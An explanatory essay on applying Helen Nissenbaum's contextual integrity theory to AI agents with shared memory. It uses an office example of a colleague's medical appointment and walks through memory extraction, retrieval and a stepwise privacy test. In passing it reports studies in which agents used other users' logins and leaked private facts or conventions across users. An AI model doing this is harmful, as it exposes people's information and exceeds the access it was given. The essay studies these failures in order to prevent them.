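# Contextual integrity as a test for when an AI agent may pass one person's remembered facts to another

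## How an assistant comes to know one person's facts while serving another

An AI agent is a system, built on a large language model, that keeps memories, uses tools such as a calendar or an email account, and acts for people. Many agents now deal with several people and can tell one of them a fact that another mentioned weeks earlier. Contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, offers one way to judge whether they should. It holds that information flows properly when it follows the norms of the social setting in which someone shared it.

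A principal is a person on whose behalf an agent acts or whose instructions it takes. Engineers use "context" for the text that a model reads, while Nissenbaum uses it for a social sphere such as health care, work or family, with its own roles, purposes and norms. From here on, "context" has only Nissenbaum's sense. The prompt is everything the model reads for one reply.

In the example used throughout, Sam works in an office where the staff share an assistant. He tells it privately that he is unavailable on Tuesday from 10 to 11 because of a medical appointment. Maya, a colleague, then asks the assistant to schedule a meeting with him, and Priya, who works in human resources, asks it about his absences. The case adapts two examples from *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026), a set of test scenarios for agents that a team shares. *PiSAs* notes that human resources may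 properly learn of a medical appointment but a colleague checking availability should not, and that scheduling requires the hours without the reason. Sam's message therefore contains the hours, which Maya needs, and the reason, which she should not learn but Priya may be entitled to know.

### From Sam's message to Maya's answer

A language model on its own retains nothing from one conversation to the next. To give it memory, other software saves text from earlier conversations and pastes some of it into later prompts. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Rethinking How to Remember*. The software divides a conversation into windows by turn, session or topic. A language model reads each window under a fixed instruction and writes out the key facts as short entries. Each entry is called a memory item, and the agent can retrieve it in a later conversation.

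From Sam's message the model might write "Sam unavailable Tuesday 10–11, medical appointment". It might equally write one item for the hours and another for the appointment, or leave out the reason. These outcomes are very different for Sam, but the people who design the extraction step mostly focus on other concerns. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that systems choose what to keep by its salience or by how well it compresses, and rarely consider whether the record also carries its source and the limits on who may use it.

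Condensing a conversation into short entries loses detail. Sun and colleagues checked how many of the words in the correct answers to test questions survived in the extracted entries, and found that the entries lost 14.5% more than the original dialogue did. In one case the word "trans" was missing. They treat this as a problem of accuracy, since an agent cannot answer from details it no longer has. For privacy, it is more serious to lose the circumstances in which something was said. Ding and colleagues note that summarising often collapses many episodes with known sources into a single summary with none. It can also remove any sign that Sam was speaking in private. Some systems, including the one that Sun and colleagues propose, then group the entries by person and write a profile of each, including inferred personality traits. Such a profile is a derived memory, which the system made from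 other items rather than being told.

If Sam has second thoughts and deletes the conversation, the saved item may remain. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that saved memories are stored separately from chat history, and that deleting a chat does not automatically delete a memory saved from it.

Then Maya asks for a meeting with Sam on Tuesday morning. The software turns her request into a search query, fetches the items that match it best, and gives them to the model along with the request. The model answers that Sam has a medical appointment until 11 and proposes 11:30, or it puts the same explanation in a calendar invitation that goes to six people. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) calls this kind of threat compositional. Each step works as designed, but running them in sequence for a different audience causes the breach.

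### Why the search ignores who is asking

Retrieval usually works by comparing meanings. A separate model converts every memory item into a long list of numbers, an embedding, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts the query too. The software then scores each item *e* against the query *q* by cosine similarity,

sim(*e*, *q*) = (*e* · *q*) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*q*‖),

which comes close to 1 when the two lists, taken as vectors, point in nearly the same direction. The items with the highest scores go into the prompt.

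That formula doesn't include who is asking. Maya's request mentions Sam and Tuesday morning, so Sam's item scores high, and it would score just as high if a stranger had typed the same words. A better search engine would, if anything, make this worse, because the reason for Sam's absence is among the most relevant items in the store for somebody trying to find him on Tuesday.

Adding the asker's name to the query does not stop a search of a shared store from returning other people's notes, because the name is only more text to match. To measure this, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, filled a shared store with 763 logins belonging to the 99 simulated users of AppWorld, a test environment of imitation apps. For each of 414 tasks, they fetched the five notes that best matched a query made of the requester's name and the task. For 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required,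 another user's login was among the five. Across 54 combinations of note style, query, search method and number of notes, the figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%. Only dividing the store by user kept other users' logins out of the results.

A fact in the prompt has not yet reached anyone, though, and So and colleagues separate the steps. In their environment the probability of harm is a product:

Pr(harm) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(use, given exposure) × Pr(account changes, given use).

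Exposure means another person's login enters the prompt, and use means the agent acts with it. Use was rare under ordinary retrieval. An agent running on a DeepSeek model used another person's login in none of 60 tasks when the notes described past sessions, and in 3 of 60 when the notes stated the logins as facts about the current user. Use was common in a stress test, where the researchers removed the user's own login for one app and supplied only one belonging to someone else, worded as the user's own record. Each of seven models used that login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. In paired runs whose notes differed only in whether each line named its owner, naming the owner cut misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1.

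The low misuse rates are a poor guide to Sam's appointment. An agent can tell that a login is the wrong one, and it hardly ever errs when the right one is also available. Restoring the user's own login cut misuse from 31 of 35 runs to 1 with the DeepSeek model and to none with Claude Sonnet 5. With Sam's reason, the agent has no correct alternative to use instead. The reason is true and concerns the right person, and repeating it makes the answer to Maya look more helpful.

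Permission therefore has to be checked in a separate step. Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Remembers What?*, built a memory system that first finds the items a given user, working with a given agent, may read, then ranks only those by cosine similarity. This still requires a rule for deciding who may read each item. Liu, for instance, would choose the permitted readers from the people present when the agent recorded it.

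### Whose agent is it?

Designers have built most assistants to serve one person. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, call this the single-user assumption. Even the standard chat format has only one "user" role for whatever a human types. They reviewed 58 studies in which other people became involved, 53 of them from 2025 and 2026. Three arrangements cover most of what they found, and Sam's fact reaches Maya at a different point in each.

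A personal agent has one owner but also talks to outsiders. Liu compares it to a human executive assistant, who talks privately with the boss and also writes to the boss's contacts. If the assistant were Sam's own, Maya would be an outsider sending it a message. OpenClaw's *Session management*, the documentation for one such agent, shows how easily the owner's conversations can mix with those of outsiders. By default, OpenClaw puts all direct messages into a single session, which is convenient for one person who writes from several apps. The developers warn that if several people can message the agent and the owner keeps this default, one person's private messages would be visible to another. They recommend a separate session for each sender on each channel. Group chats have their own sessions by default.

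A shared agent serves a team or a household. Chen and colleagues describe homes where one assistant controls the devices for people who like different temperatures, and a voice assistant that could reveal one user's sensitive disclosure when another user asked it a question. According to Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*, the company's workplace chat assistant attaches its memory to channels rather than to people. What it learns in a public channel becomes available across the whole workspace. Each private channel has its own store, which anyone in that channel can read and correct, and direct messages stay separate. How widely Sam's remark could be shared would therefore depend on where he typed it.

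Separately owned agents each work for their own principal and exchange messages. Maya's agent would write to Sam's agent about Tuesday, and Sam's agent would reply. Maya's agent cannot search Sam's memory, so it can learn the reason only from that exchange. In a shared system, as Gupta and colleagues point out, the fact can also pass through the common memory and the internal messages between agents.

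The number of agents does not determine the arrangement. A team may share a system with one agent, one agent per employee under a coordinator, or one agent per employee with no coordinator, and Gupta and colleagues test all three. Some cases fall outside the scheme. Chen and colleagues report on two people who ran the same application in separate sessions, without meaning to share anything, over a temporary store that did not distinguish between them. Chen and colleagues also counted 123 roles for people other than the main user, 23 of which belonged to people who never operated the assistant, such as a friend whose details are in somebody's mailbox or a bystander whose voice a microphone picks up.

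Keeping each person's memory separate would prevent Maya from learning about Sam's appointment. It would also prevent her from learning the hours he is away, which he presumably wanted colleagues to know, and Priya would get nothing. The office needs an assistant that gives different people different parts of the same item, and separating memory by person doesn't determine which parts each should get.

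### When one user's convention spoils another's answer

Shared memory can also cause errors that don't affect anyone's privacy. Suppose Sam had told the assistant that by "morning" he means before ten. Maya asks for a morning meeting with a client, and the assistant, applying Sam's usage, reports that the morning is full even though 10:15 is free. Maya gets a wrong answer but learns nothing about Sam that she shouldn't know. Wang and colleagues treat the two problems separately by giving each item two limits. One covers the users and agents for whom the item is valid, and the other covers those who can receive it without exposing the person it came from. Only users and agents within both limits may read the item.

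In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call the failure of validity "unintentional cross-user contamination". An innocent interaction with one user leaves information in shared memory that is valid only for that user, and the agent later applies it to someone else, harming them. In their opening example, a user asks a hospital database agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent correctly answers 2 and stores the exchange. A later user asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, and the agent again answers 2, although the right answer is 0.

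To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 34 conventions of this kind, each sensible for the person who introduced it. Some changed the meaning of a term, some changed how the agent processed its results, such as by rounding costs, and some changed how it worked, such as by counting each patient once. They tested 25 of them on EHRAgent, which writes code to query medical records and reuses its past solutions, with the MIMIC-III and eICU hospital databases. They tested the other 9 on an agent that could see everyone's full conversation history in a simulated Slack workspace. Both agents ran on GPT-4o. The researchers paired each convention with up to three later tasks that the agent solved correctly without it, then ran those tasks three times with the earlier exchange in memory. As a remedy, they also tried having a language model rewrite each exchange before storage to remove anything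 specific to the user. The table gives the share of later runs that the convention altered.

| Data | Meaning of a term | Processing of results | Way of working | All | All, after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59.3% | 68.9% | 44.4% | 59.6% | 41% |
| eICU | 88.9% | 66.7% | 63.6% | 70.7% | 33% |
| Slack | 83.3% | 20.0% | 66.7% | 57.4% | 6% |

These figures don't estimate how often contamination happens in a working office, because Yang and colleagues chose later tasks that resembled the earlier ones, and EHRAgent's memory held only five records. It fetched four of them each time, so it was almost bound to retrieve the troublesome one. GPT-4o is also an old model now. The experiment does show that an agent that has retrieved such a record will often follow it, and that the user may never find out. On eICU, nearly all the failures were confident wrong answers, but on MIMIC-III,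 whose tables are more complicated, 41% of the failures produced no answer, which a user can at least see.

Rewriting nearly fixed the Slack agent, whose memory was plain conversation. It helped EHRAgent much less, because it cleaned up the wording of a record but left the program code in it unchanged. One user had asked for the size of the change in a patient's breathing rate, without a plus or minus sign. The rewriting step deleted that request from the record, but the stored code still subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. A later user who asked for the ordinary change, last reading minus first, got 26 instead of −1. A privacy filter would have let that record through, because a preference for unsigned numbers isn't private information.

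## What contextual integrity says about privacy

The office assistant needs a rule that lets Maya learn when Sam is away but not why, and that may let Priya learn both. According to Nissenbaum, whether a disclosure violates someone's privacy depends on who tells whom, whom the information is about, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. She has long argued that sorting facts into private and public is a mistake in general. Sorting can't give the assistant the rule it needs, because the reason for Sam's absence would get the same label whoever asked for it.

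### From spheres of justice to norms of information

Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, quote two older definitions of privacy. Charles Fried called it the control we have over information about ourselves, and Ruth Gavison called it a limitation of others' access to an individual. Nissenbaum came to the subject because such definitions deal badly with the recording of what people do in public. *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (Nissenbaum, 1998) describes how those who record people's ordinary commercial and public dealings can pass the records to third and fourth parties, usually for a fee or a favour. A shopper at the till, for example, shows the contents of her basket to everyone in the queue. If privacy covered only what she had kept hidden, she would have little reason to object when a data broker bought five years of her receipts.

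*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) builds on the work of the political philosopher Michael Walzer. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Walzer argued that different social goods belong to different spheres, each with its own principle of distribution. Medical care should go to the sick and public office to the qualified. He called it tyranny when people use an advantage in one sphere, such as money, to take the goods of another. Nissenbaum applied this idea to information, which also has proper ways to flow within each sphere. Her conclusion that public surveillance is an injustice and "even tyranny" relies on Walzer's sense of the word, since in the ordinary sense it would seem exaggerated for something like a loyalty card.

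The 2004 theory has two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness determine what people may reveal in a given context. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a patient who tells his doctor about his physical condition but not his investments, and does the opposite with his financial adviser. Norms of distribution determine where the information may go afterwards. Zimmer points out that friends tell each other almost anything, but that this doesn't make them free to repeat it. Breaking either kind of norm violates contextual integrity. These norms apply everywhere, including public places such as Times Square, where it is odd to walk up to a stranger and ask for her name.

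Sam did nothing inappropriate when he told the assistant about his appointment. Any violation would come at the distribution stage, when the assistant passed the reason on to Maya.

Nissenbaum later gave up the division of norms into two kinds. In *Privacy in Context*, she explains that she had set appropriateness apart because the type of information so strongly affects whether people feel wronged. Efforts to formalise the theory then showed that the type of information and the conditions on passing it along work in the same way, as variables in a single norm.

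### The four theses

In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) states the developed theory as four theses. Each thesis adds to the one before, so a reader may accept the first and reject the rest.

The first thesis is that privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow is any passage of information from one party to another. Nissenbaum chose the word because alternatives such as "share" and "collect" carry assumptions. She does not presume that information should be withheld. In a common example from computer science, Eve listens in while Alice and Bob talk, and Nissenbaum denies that this always violates their privacy. She also objects to the common demand that people trade some privacy for security or convenience, which makes sense only if privacy means withholding information. In her view, a tenant who shows a landlord proof of income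 has given up no privacy.

Under the second thesis, a flow is appropriate when it conforms to the informational norms of its context, or at least doesn't contravene them. Besides roles, a context has characteristic activities (in health care, examinations and blood tests), categories of information (symptoms, diagnoses) and purposes. Nissenbaum regards the purposes as the essence of a context and admits that she didn't stress them enough in earlier work. Places don't define contexts, although some, such as hospitals and schools, are closely associated with one. She prefers "norm" to "rule" because many informational norms are unwritten, vague or known only locally. It is normal, for example, for coworkers not to ask about each other's salaries and for the tax authority to require everyone to state their earnings.

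The last two theses matter most in practice. The third is that a complete informational norm has five parameters: sender, recipient, subject, information type and transmission principle. The fourth is that people can judge the norms themselves on ethical grounds.

### The five parameters

A single flow can be written as a list of five values:

flow = (sender, recipient, subject, information type, transmission principle).

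An informational norm permits, requires or forbids flows whose parameters have certain values. The first three parameters are the actors, namely the sender, the recipient and the subject, who is the person the information is about. Each is identified by the role in which they are acting, such as nurse, uncle or customer. One person can fill two of these positions, as when a patient describes his own symptoms and is both sender and subject. The information type is the kind of fact, in the categories the context uses, such as grades and test scores in schools or diagnoses and prescriptions in clinics. *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (Nissenbaum, 2015) counts three parameters because it groups the actors together, but the content is the same.

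The transmission principle is the condition under which information passes from one party to another. Nissenbaum compares it to a sluicegate. For example, a credit bureau sends a mortgage applicant's credit report to the bank on condition that the applicant has signed a waiver. Nissenbaum's 2010 book *Privacy in Context*, which Internet2 excerpts at length, lists many other conditions. Confidentiality forbids the recipient to pass the information on. Under reciprocity, information flows both ways, as it does between friends but not between a patient and a physician. Information may also pass because the recipient is entitled to it, needs it, buys it, or has the power to compel someone to reveal it. Another condition is consent, which someone other than the subject can give, as when a parent consents for a child.

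Sam's doctor refers him to a cardiologist and describes his chest pains in a letter, in confidence, so that the cardiologist can treat him. Nobody would object to this. Bit by Bit's *6.6.3 Privacy* gives the standard contrast between a doctor who shares records with another doctor and one who sells them to a marketing company. That contrast changes the recipient and the terms at once, so it can't show which change matters, and the table therefore changes one value at a time.

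| Value changed | The new flow | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Sam's bank, which saw his symptoms on an insurance form, describes them to the cardiologist | Passing on symptoms is no part of a bank's role |
| Recipient | The doctor describes Sam's symptoms to his employer | An employer is not treating him |
| Subject | The doctor describes the chest pains of Sam's neighbour, whom the cardiologist has never met | The cardiologist has no patient to treat |
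| Information type | The doctor tells the cardiologist Sam's salary | Treatment doesn't depend on it |
| Transmission principle | The doctor sells the description to the cardiologist, who is looking for customers | Doctors hold symptoms in confidence and may not trade in them |

When one change makes a flow of information inappropriate, a second change can make it appropriate again. If Sam asks his doctor to write to his employer that he must avoid heavy lifting, the employer becomes a proper recipient, but only for that type of information and only at Sam's request. Even a carefully compiled list of forbidden recipients or sensitive topics will therefore be wrong in some cases. Nissenbaum argues in the 2015 article that no single parameter can determine whether a flow is appropriate, and that attempts to reduce privacy to "sensitive" information or to control over information have caused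 decades of confusion.

It also follows that a question with a missing value, such as "May a doctor reveal a patient's symptoms?", often has no answer. The 2019 article cites two large survey experiments by Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum in support. They varied the parameters in short descriptions of information practices and asked people to judge each one. In the lecture *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2025) illustrates the pattern by asking whether it is acceptable for a professor to tell the department chair about a student's poor attendance without the student's consent. All five parameters affected respondents' judgments, and the researchers concluded that people read an incomplete description in different ways. These results are evidence of how people judge privacy, but they don't show that those judgments are right, which the fourth thesis addresses.

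Specifying five values every time is laborious, and Nissenbaum allows shortcuts in the 2019 article. In health care, one can usually assume that the subject is the patient. An application meant only for friends might reasonably use the subject's consent as its only transmission principle. A shortcut is safe only while its assumption holds, and the second would fail if the application began to admit users' employers.

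The list of parameters may also be too short. Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who helped to formalise the theory, urged Nissenbaum to add a parameter for use, because American privacy rules for health and finance often mention what a recipient does with information. She writes that she is increasingly persuaded because of company takeovers, in which a buyer acquires data that the seller could never have sent it under the existing rules. The same issue would arise on a smaller scale if the office assistant left Sam off a demanding project because of his medical appointment. Sam would have grounds for complaint even if the assistant never mentioned the appointment to anyone.

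### When a flow breaks a norm

Nissenbaum evaluates an information flow in two stages, so that the theory does not condemn every departure from custom. The first stage compares the flow with the norms of its context. *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, distinguishes three results: the flow conforms to the norms, it breaks one (a breach), or no norm covers it (a lacuna). If the flow conforms, the analysis ends. A breach or a lacuna leads to the second stage.

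The full definition in the 2019 article requires flows to conform to *legitimate* norms, and *entrenched* norms, the ones people already follow, may not be legitimate. The 2025 lecture therefore presents conformity with entrenched norms as only a first approximation. If everyone in an office expected managers to read out the reasons for sick leave at the Monday meeting, a manager who did so would conform to the entrenched norm, and an evaluator who checked only for conformity would find nothing wrong.

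The second stage has three layers. The evaluator first looks at the interests of the people affected, asking who gains, who loses, and whose power over others grows. The second layer covers general moral and political values, such as fairness, autonomy, free speech and democracy. For instance, a practice might bring large total benefits but none to the people who bear its risks. Finally, the evaluator asks whether the flow serves or undermines the purposes of the context. Nissenbaum considers this last layer the distinctive part of her theory. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) treats privacy norms as legitimate to the extent that they support the ends, purposes and values of their context.

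Suppose that employers could obtain job applicants' diagnoses from their doctors. Employers would gain healthier staff, and applicants with illnesses would lose work. Nissenbaum thinks that debates over how to weigh these interests leave out what the practice would do to health care. Patients who feared that their information would reach the wrong people might lie to their doctors, move from one doctor to another, or stay away. They would put their own and other people's health at risk, so the practice would defeat the purpose for which doctors diagnose patients.

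The same layer can count against the patient. Doctors must report certain diseases to public health officials, who can then find the source of an outbreak and contain it. This departs from strict confidentiality, but in the 2010 book Nissenbaum accepts it because it supports the values of health care. She denies that it rests on a general trade-off between the patient's interests and everyone else's.

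These two arguments can conflict. In the short essay, Nissenbaum defends medical confidentiality because people with a stigmatised condition might otherwise not seek care, which endangers the community if the condition is a sexually transmitted disease. But a duty to report such a disease might also keep people away from the clinic, in which case preventing infection is a reason both for and against reporting. Deciding between them requires evidence on how many people avoid testing because of reporting and how many infections it prevents. Nissenbaum also acknowledges disagreement about the purposes themselves, such as whether prevention matters more than cure, or whether a doctor should respect every choice a patient makes.

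Voting is the most convincing example of the third layer. Voters cast secret ballots, while members of a parliament vote in the open, although the information type, a vote, looks the same. Secrecy protects voters from intimidation and gives each an equal voice. Open voting exposes representatives to some of the same pressure, but citizens need it to hold them to account, so a single rule for all votes would be wrong in one of the two cases.

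The evaluation favors established norms by default. In the 2010 book, Nissenbaum calls a breach of an entrenched norm a prima facie violation, meaning that it counts as a violation unless someone shows that the new practice is morally superior. She recommends comparing the old and new practices by how effectively each promotes the values of the context. Convenience for the company that introduced the practice wouldn't be enough. The presumption can be overcome, though, and in the 2015 article Nissenbaum notes that many old flows were poor ones that had survived only because of the limits of earlier technology.

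She favours established norms because they represent a settled compromise among many interests and values, reached over a long time. She anticipates the objection that practices survive because they suit the powerful, but answers only with the hope that the three-layer evaluation will expose such cases.

The presumption also cannot be applied when a practice has no precedent. Nissenbaum originally described the second stage as comparing an old practice with a new one. By 2019, audiences had shown her many information practices with no reasonable predecessor, and she concluded that an evaluator can map the flow and go through the three layers without one. This matters for an assistant that repeats a colleague's remark weeks later to someone who was not there, because the assistant could be compared to a secretary, a noticeboard or a personnel file, and each comparison would bring in different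 norms.

### How the theory differs from its rivals

Several other ideas of privacy are simpler to apply, and many systems use them. They often give the same result as contextual integrity, so the best cases for comparing them are those where the results differ.

Under contextual integrity, Sam loses no privacy when his doctor writes to the cardiologist. If privacy were secrecy, he would be giving some up in the hope that the treatment was worth it. Defining privacy as secrecy also leaves out wrongs done with facts that anyone can see. In the short essay, Nissenbaum considers toll roads that identify cars by radio tags. A toll collector who takes cash doesn't know who the drivers are and soon forgets them, but the tags feed a permanent central record that is linked to credit cards and open to many other people. The information type, the recipients and the terms have all changed, yet on the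 secrecy view drivers lose nothing, because they are in public either way. Nissenbaum treats the changes as a reason to investigate, and the tags might still pass the second stage.

Data minimisation is the principle that an organisation should collect only what it needs for a specified purpose. In the 2015 article, Nissenbaum objects that the collector may choose any purpose it likes. A clinic might announce that it collects patients' diagnoses and email addresses to sell them to drug advertisers. If it collects nothing else, it satisfies minimisation but still breaks the norm of medical confidentiality. The principle can also be too strict. Friends violate no norm when they tell each other far more about their day than any specified purpose would require.

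European data protection law limits the collector's freedom somewhat by requiring purposes to be specified, explicit and legitimate, and by restricting later processing that is incompatible with them. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), a paper on privacy harms in AI systems, finds that this captures part of Nissenbaum's idea. The legal concept of purpose doesn't fully cover the actors, information types and transmission principles. For example, "running the office" is a plausible purpose for everything the shared assistant remembers, and it doesn't distinguish Maya from Priya.

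The most influential rival to contextual integrity treats privacy as personal control over information, usually exercised through consent. The two views disagree about disease reporting. A doctor informs health officials of a patient's disease whether or not the patient agrees, so on the control view the patient loses some privacy for the sake of public health. Nissenbaum holds that the patient's privacy is intact because the flow is appropriate. A flow can also be improper even when the person has consented to it. A patient might click "I agree" on a health application whose terms allow it to sell her diagnosis to employers. The sale is acceptable if consent is enough, but contextual integrity still requires the evaluator to ask how such sales affect patients and health care.

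In her 2025 lecture, Nissenbaum said that subjects' consent may be neither necessary nor sufficient. Control is one transmission principle among many, and the right one for some flows. She also raised a practical objection in the lecture, that consent leaves the decision to the people least able to assess its implications. In a 2011 article on online privacy, she had already rejected reliance on notice and consent and called for substantive norms, specific to each context, on what websites may collect and with whom they may share it. Defenders of control could reply that people's own choices reflect their circumstances better than any norm does. Sam may be happy for everyone to know about his appointment, or may have a particular reason to hide it from Maya. The theory can accommodate such preferences where the context's norms require consent, but not where they give the subject no say.

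Access control, the standard method in computer security, determines who may open a record. In its role-based form, each job comes with a set of permissions. Suppose Sam's cardiologist opens his file to prepare for his visit, then tells Sam's employer about it over dinner. Her role allowed her to read the file, and the system does not restrict what she says about it afterward. Contextual integrity treats the dinner conversation as a second flow, with a new sender and recipient, that breaches the confidence under which she received the information.

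In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, Barth, Datta, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2006) turned this difference into a formal language. Compared with role-based access control, their norms also account for whom the information is about, how it is transmitted, and what the parties have done before or must do afterwards. Each norm either allows or disallows an action. They wrote the norms in temporal logic, a logic of statements about past and future, so that standard procedures can answer several questions about whether a course of action complies.

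An assistant with a memory is always in the cardiologist's position. It has to read Sam's entry to schedule around it, so a check on whether it may read the entry will pass every time. *Beyond Disclosure* makes the same distinction between legitimately accessing information and legitimately transferring it between contexts. Repeating the reason to Maya would be a transfer, so we need to know which context's norms apply before we can decide whether the assistant may do it.

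## Which context governs a remembered fact

Sam's colleague Maya also captains the office football team, which arranges its matches through the same assistant. When she asks whether Sam is free on Tuesday, she may be asking as a colleague or as a captain, in the same window and in the same words, and different norms may apply. The assistant therefore has to work out which context the exchange belongs to, and it can't tell from software divisions such as sessions, projects and workspaces alone.

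### Why a chat session is not a context

In 2012 the White House proposed a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights. Under its principle of "Respect for Context", companies would handle people's data consistently with the context in which people had provided it. Privacy campaigners and technology companies both welcomed the plan. In her 2015 article, Nissenbaum suspected that they could agree because they understood "context" differently. She identified four meanings of the word in the debate: a technical platform, a business practice, an industry sector and a social domain.

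If the platform is the context, any flow of information that the system makes possible is proper. Mark Zuckerberg once said that Facebook had changed norms because it had changed how information actually moved, and Nissenbaum observes that on this reading he was right by definition. Likewise, if an office gave its assistant one shared memory, it would be proper for Maya to read everything Sam typed. Nissenbaum objects that doctors owe their patients the same confidentiality on the telephone as during an office visit. A platform can also carry many contexts at once, as when people write to doctors, employers and friends from one email address. Google overlooked this when it tried to build a social network, Google Buzz, out of its email network, and the result caused outrage.

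Chat sessions, projects and workspaces are divisions of a platform, and they may not match contexts. Sam may cover several contexts in a single session by moving a client meeting, asking for help with his daughter's homework and complaining to a team-mate about his knee. His absence from work may involve a direct message, a calendar and a human resources form, all within one context. The divisions are still useful evidence of context, since a private channel helps show who was present and on what terms Sam spoke. Nissenbaum accepts that technology shapes contexts and may even help constitute them, denying only that it can determine what is proper in them.

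If business practice defined the context, each company would set its own terms, which Nissenbaum compares to a blank cheque. Industry sectors are a little better, because their members can develop common standards, but she thinks the information industry has too much to gain from personal data to be trusted to set them. Sectors also fit poorly with what people use a service for. Nissenbaum, Strandburg and Viljoen (2023), in *The Great Regulatory Dodge*, use fertility apps to show how companies that handle health information can stay outside American health privacy law. Knowing that the office assistant belongs to the software industry doesn't help us tell whether a given message concerns Sam's health, his pay or his football.

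The remaining meaning of "context" is a social domain, which is the one Nissenbaum adopts. Its purposes define it, so we can identify it by asking what an exchange is for and what roles people have in it. The topic is a poor guide. Sam's message mentions a medical appointment, but he wrote it as an employee arranging his working day, so its context is work. The norms of health care bind his clinic but wouldn't stop Sam from telling the whole office about the appointment.

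Much of the research on language models uses "context" more loosely. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, reviewed nine works that apply contextual integrity to these models and found that they mostly treat a context as the local setting of a task. One of the nine defined a context by a domain such as hospitality, an intention, and details such as the user's wish to plan a trip. Such a setting has no purposes or values of its own, so it gives no basis for judging a norm. CPS-VO's *Spotlight on Lablet Research #6*, a summary of a project to put the theory into computer scientists' terms, attributes the difference to the disciplines, since philosophers use the word for abstract spheres of life and computer scientists use it for something concrete.

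An assistant has to infer an abstract social context from a concrete situation, and nobody has a dependable method for this. *Context, Causality, and Information Flow* (Benthall, 2018) includes a survey, written with Seda Gürses and Nissenbaum, of how computer scientists have used the theory. The three suggest that a program might learn to classify a message sent within a university as part of teaching, employment or social life. Contexts also shift while people talk, and one design in the survey deals with a work forum in which an informal group starts discussing sport. Tschantz and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, reported that more work was needed on how contexts form and what determines their purposes. When an assistant can't tell which context it is in, it would do better to find out than to pick the likelier one, for example by asking Maya whether she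 wants Sam for a meeting or a match.

### The test, applied to Sam's appointment

Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider set out five steps for evaluating an information practice: identify the context, describe the flow, find the norms, compare the flow with them, and evaluate if necessary. The version below adds a step at the start for the earlier flow, because a remembered fact has already been shared once, and a step at the end for choosing an action, because the agent has to act straight away. Neither addition is part of Nissenbaum's theory.

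1. Describe the flow by which the agent learned the fact, with its context and all five parameters.
2. Describe the proposed flow in the same way.
3. Find the norms that apply to the proposed flow.
4. Decide whether the flow conforms to them, breaks one, or falls under none.
5. Share the fact, share a reduced version, ask the person who told it, or withhold it.

For Maya's request to meet Sam, the first two steps give:

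learned = (Sam, assistant, Sam, hours and medical reason, privately, to keep his calendar right)

proposed = (assistant, Maya, Sam, hours and medical reason, on request, to arrange a meeting)

Both flows belong to the work context. If the memory item reads only "Sam: medical appointment Tuesday", the agent can't complete even the first step, because the item no longer shows who supplied the fact or on what terms.

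The people who work in the office should supply the norms for the third step, since Nissenbaum argues in the 2015 article that specialists in a context are better equipped than privacy experts to identify its norms. In most offices, colleagues expect to see when others are busy but don't expect to learn about their health. Sharing Sam's hours therefore fits the norms, while sharing the reason breaks one. The assistant should reduce the message to "Sam is unavailable from 10 to 11" and run the test again before sharing it, because the reduced message is a new flow. "Sam has a private appointment" would be worse, because Maya might try to guess the reason and the extra detail wouldn't help her.

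In the theory, a breach leads to the three-layer evaluation. An assistant booking a meeting shouldn't attempt this evaluation, because it requires comparing whole practices and their effects on everyone involved. The office can do it when setting the assistant's rules.

It makes sense for the agent to ask when no norm covers a flow, or when the flow's appropriateness depends on something the agent doesn't know. Nissenbaum's texts differ slightly on flows that no norm covers. Under the second of her four theses, an agent could share whatever no norm forbids, while under the glossary such flows need further evaluation. The stricter version is safer for Sam, but explicit norms cover only a fraction of everyday flows, so an agent that recognised no unwritten norms would have to ask constantly.

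Asking permission and withholding a fact also convey information. If the assistant asks Sam whether it may tell Priya about his appointment, Sam learns that human resources is looking into his absences. If it tells Maya that it can't discuss Sam's medical matters, it has answered her question. Liu's system returns the same "not found" for a direct lookup whether the entry doesn't exist or the user isn't allowed to see it.

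The table starts from the proposed flow to Maya and changes one parameter at a time.

| Parameter changed | Proposed flow | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | The assistant tells Maya the hours and the medical reason | Share a reduced version: the hours |
| Sender | Sam's clinic tells her | Withhold everything, since the clinic owes Sam confidentiality about the visit itself |
| Recipient | The assistant tells Sam, who had forgotten | Share |
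| Subject | The appointment is his daughter's, and Sam will be at his desk | Withhold everything, since it has no bearing on the meeting |
| Information type | The reason is a client visit | Share, if colleagues normally see each other's client visits |
| Transmission principle | Maya says that Sam has agreed to her knowing | Ask Sam |

Replacing Maya with Priya wouldn't by itself change the outcome. If Priya only wants a meeting, she is acting as a colleague and needs only the hours. She may learn the reason if she is acting for human resources and asks so that she can record an absence. In that case the terms have changed as well as the recipient. Even then, human resources would normally hear the reason from Sam, so the assistant should ask him first unless the office has told its staff that the assistant reports absences.

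### When the two contexts disagree

Maya, now writing as captain, asks why Sam can't come to a practice on Tuesday morning. Players often tell each other about injuries and ailments, but Sam mentioned his appointment at work and in private. The theory does not settle which context's norms apply. Benthall and his co-authors concede that it provides "no normative clarity" about what happens when several contexts are involved, and they found software designers improvising solutions. An agent could follow the norms of the context where it learned the fact, follow the norms of the context where it would reveal the fact, or reveal it only if both sets of norms allow it.

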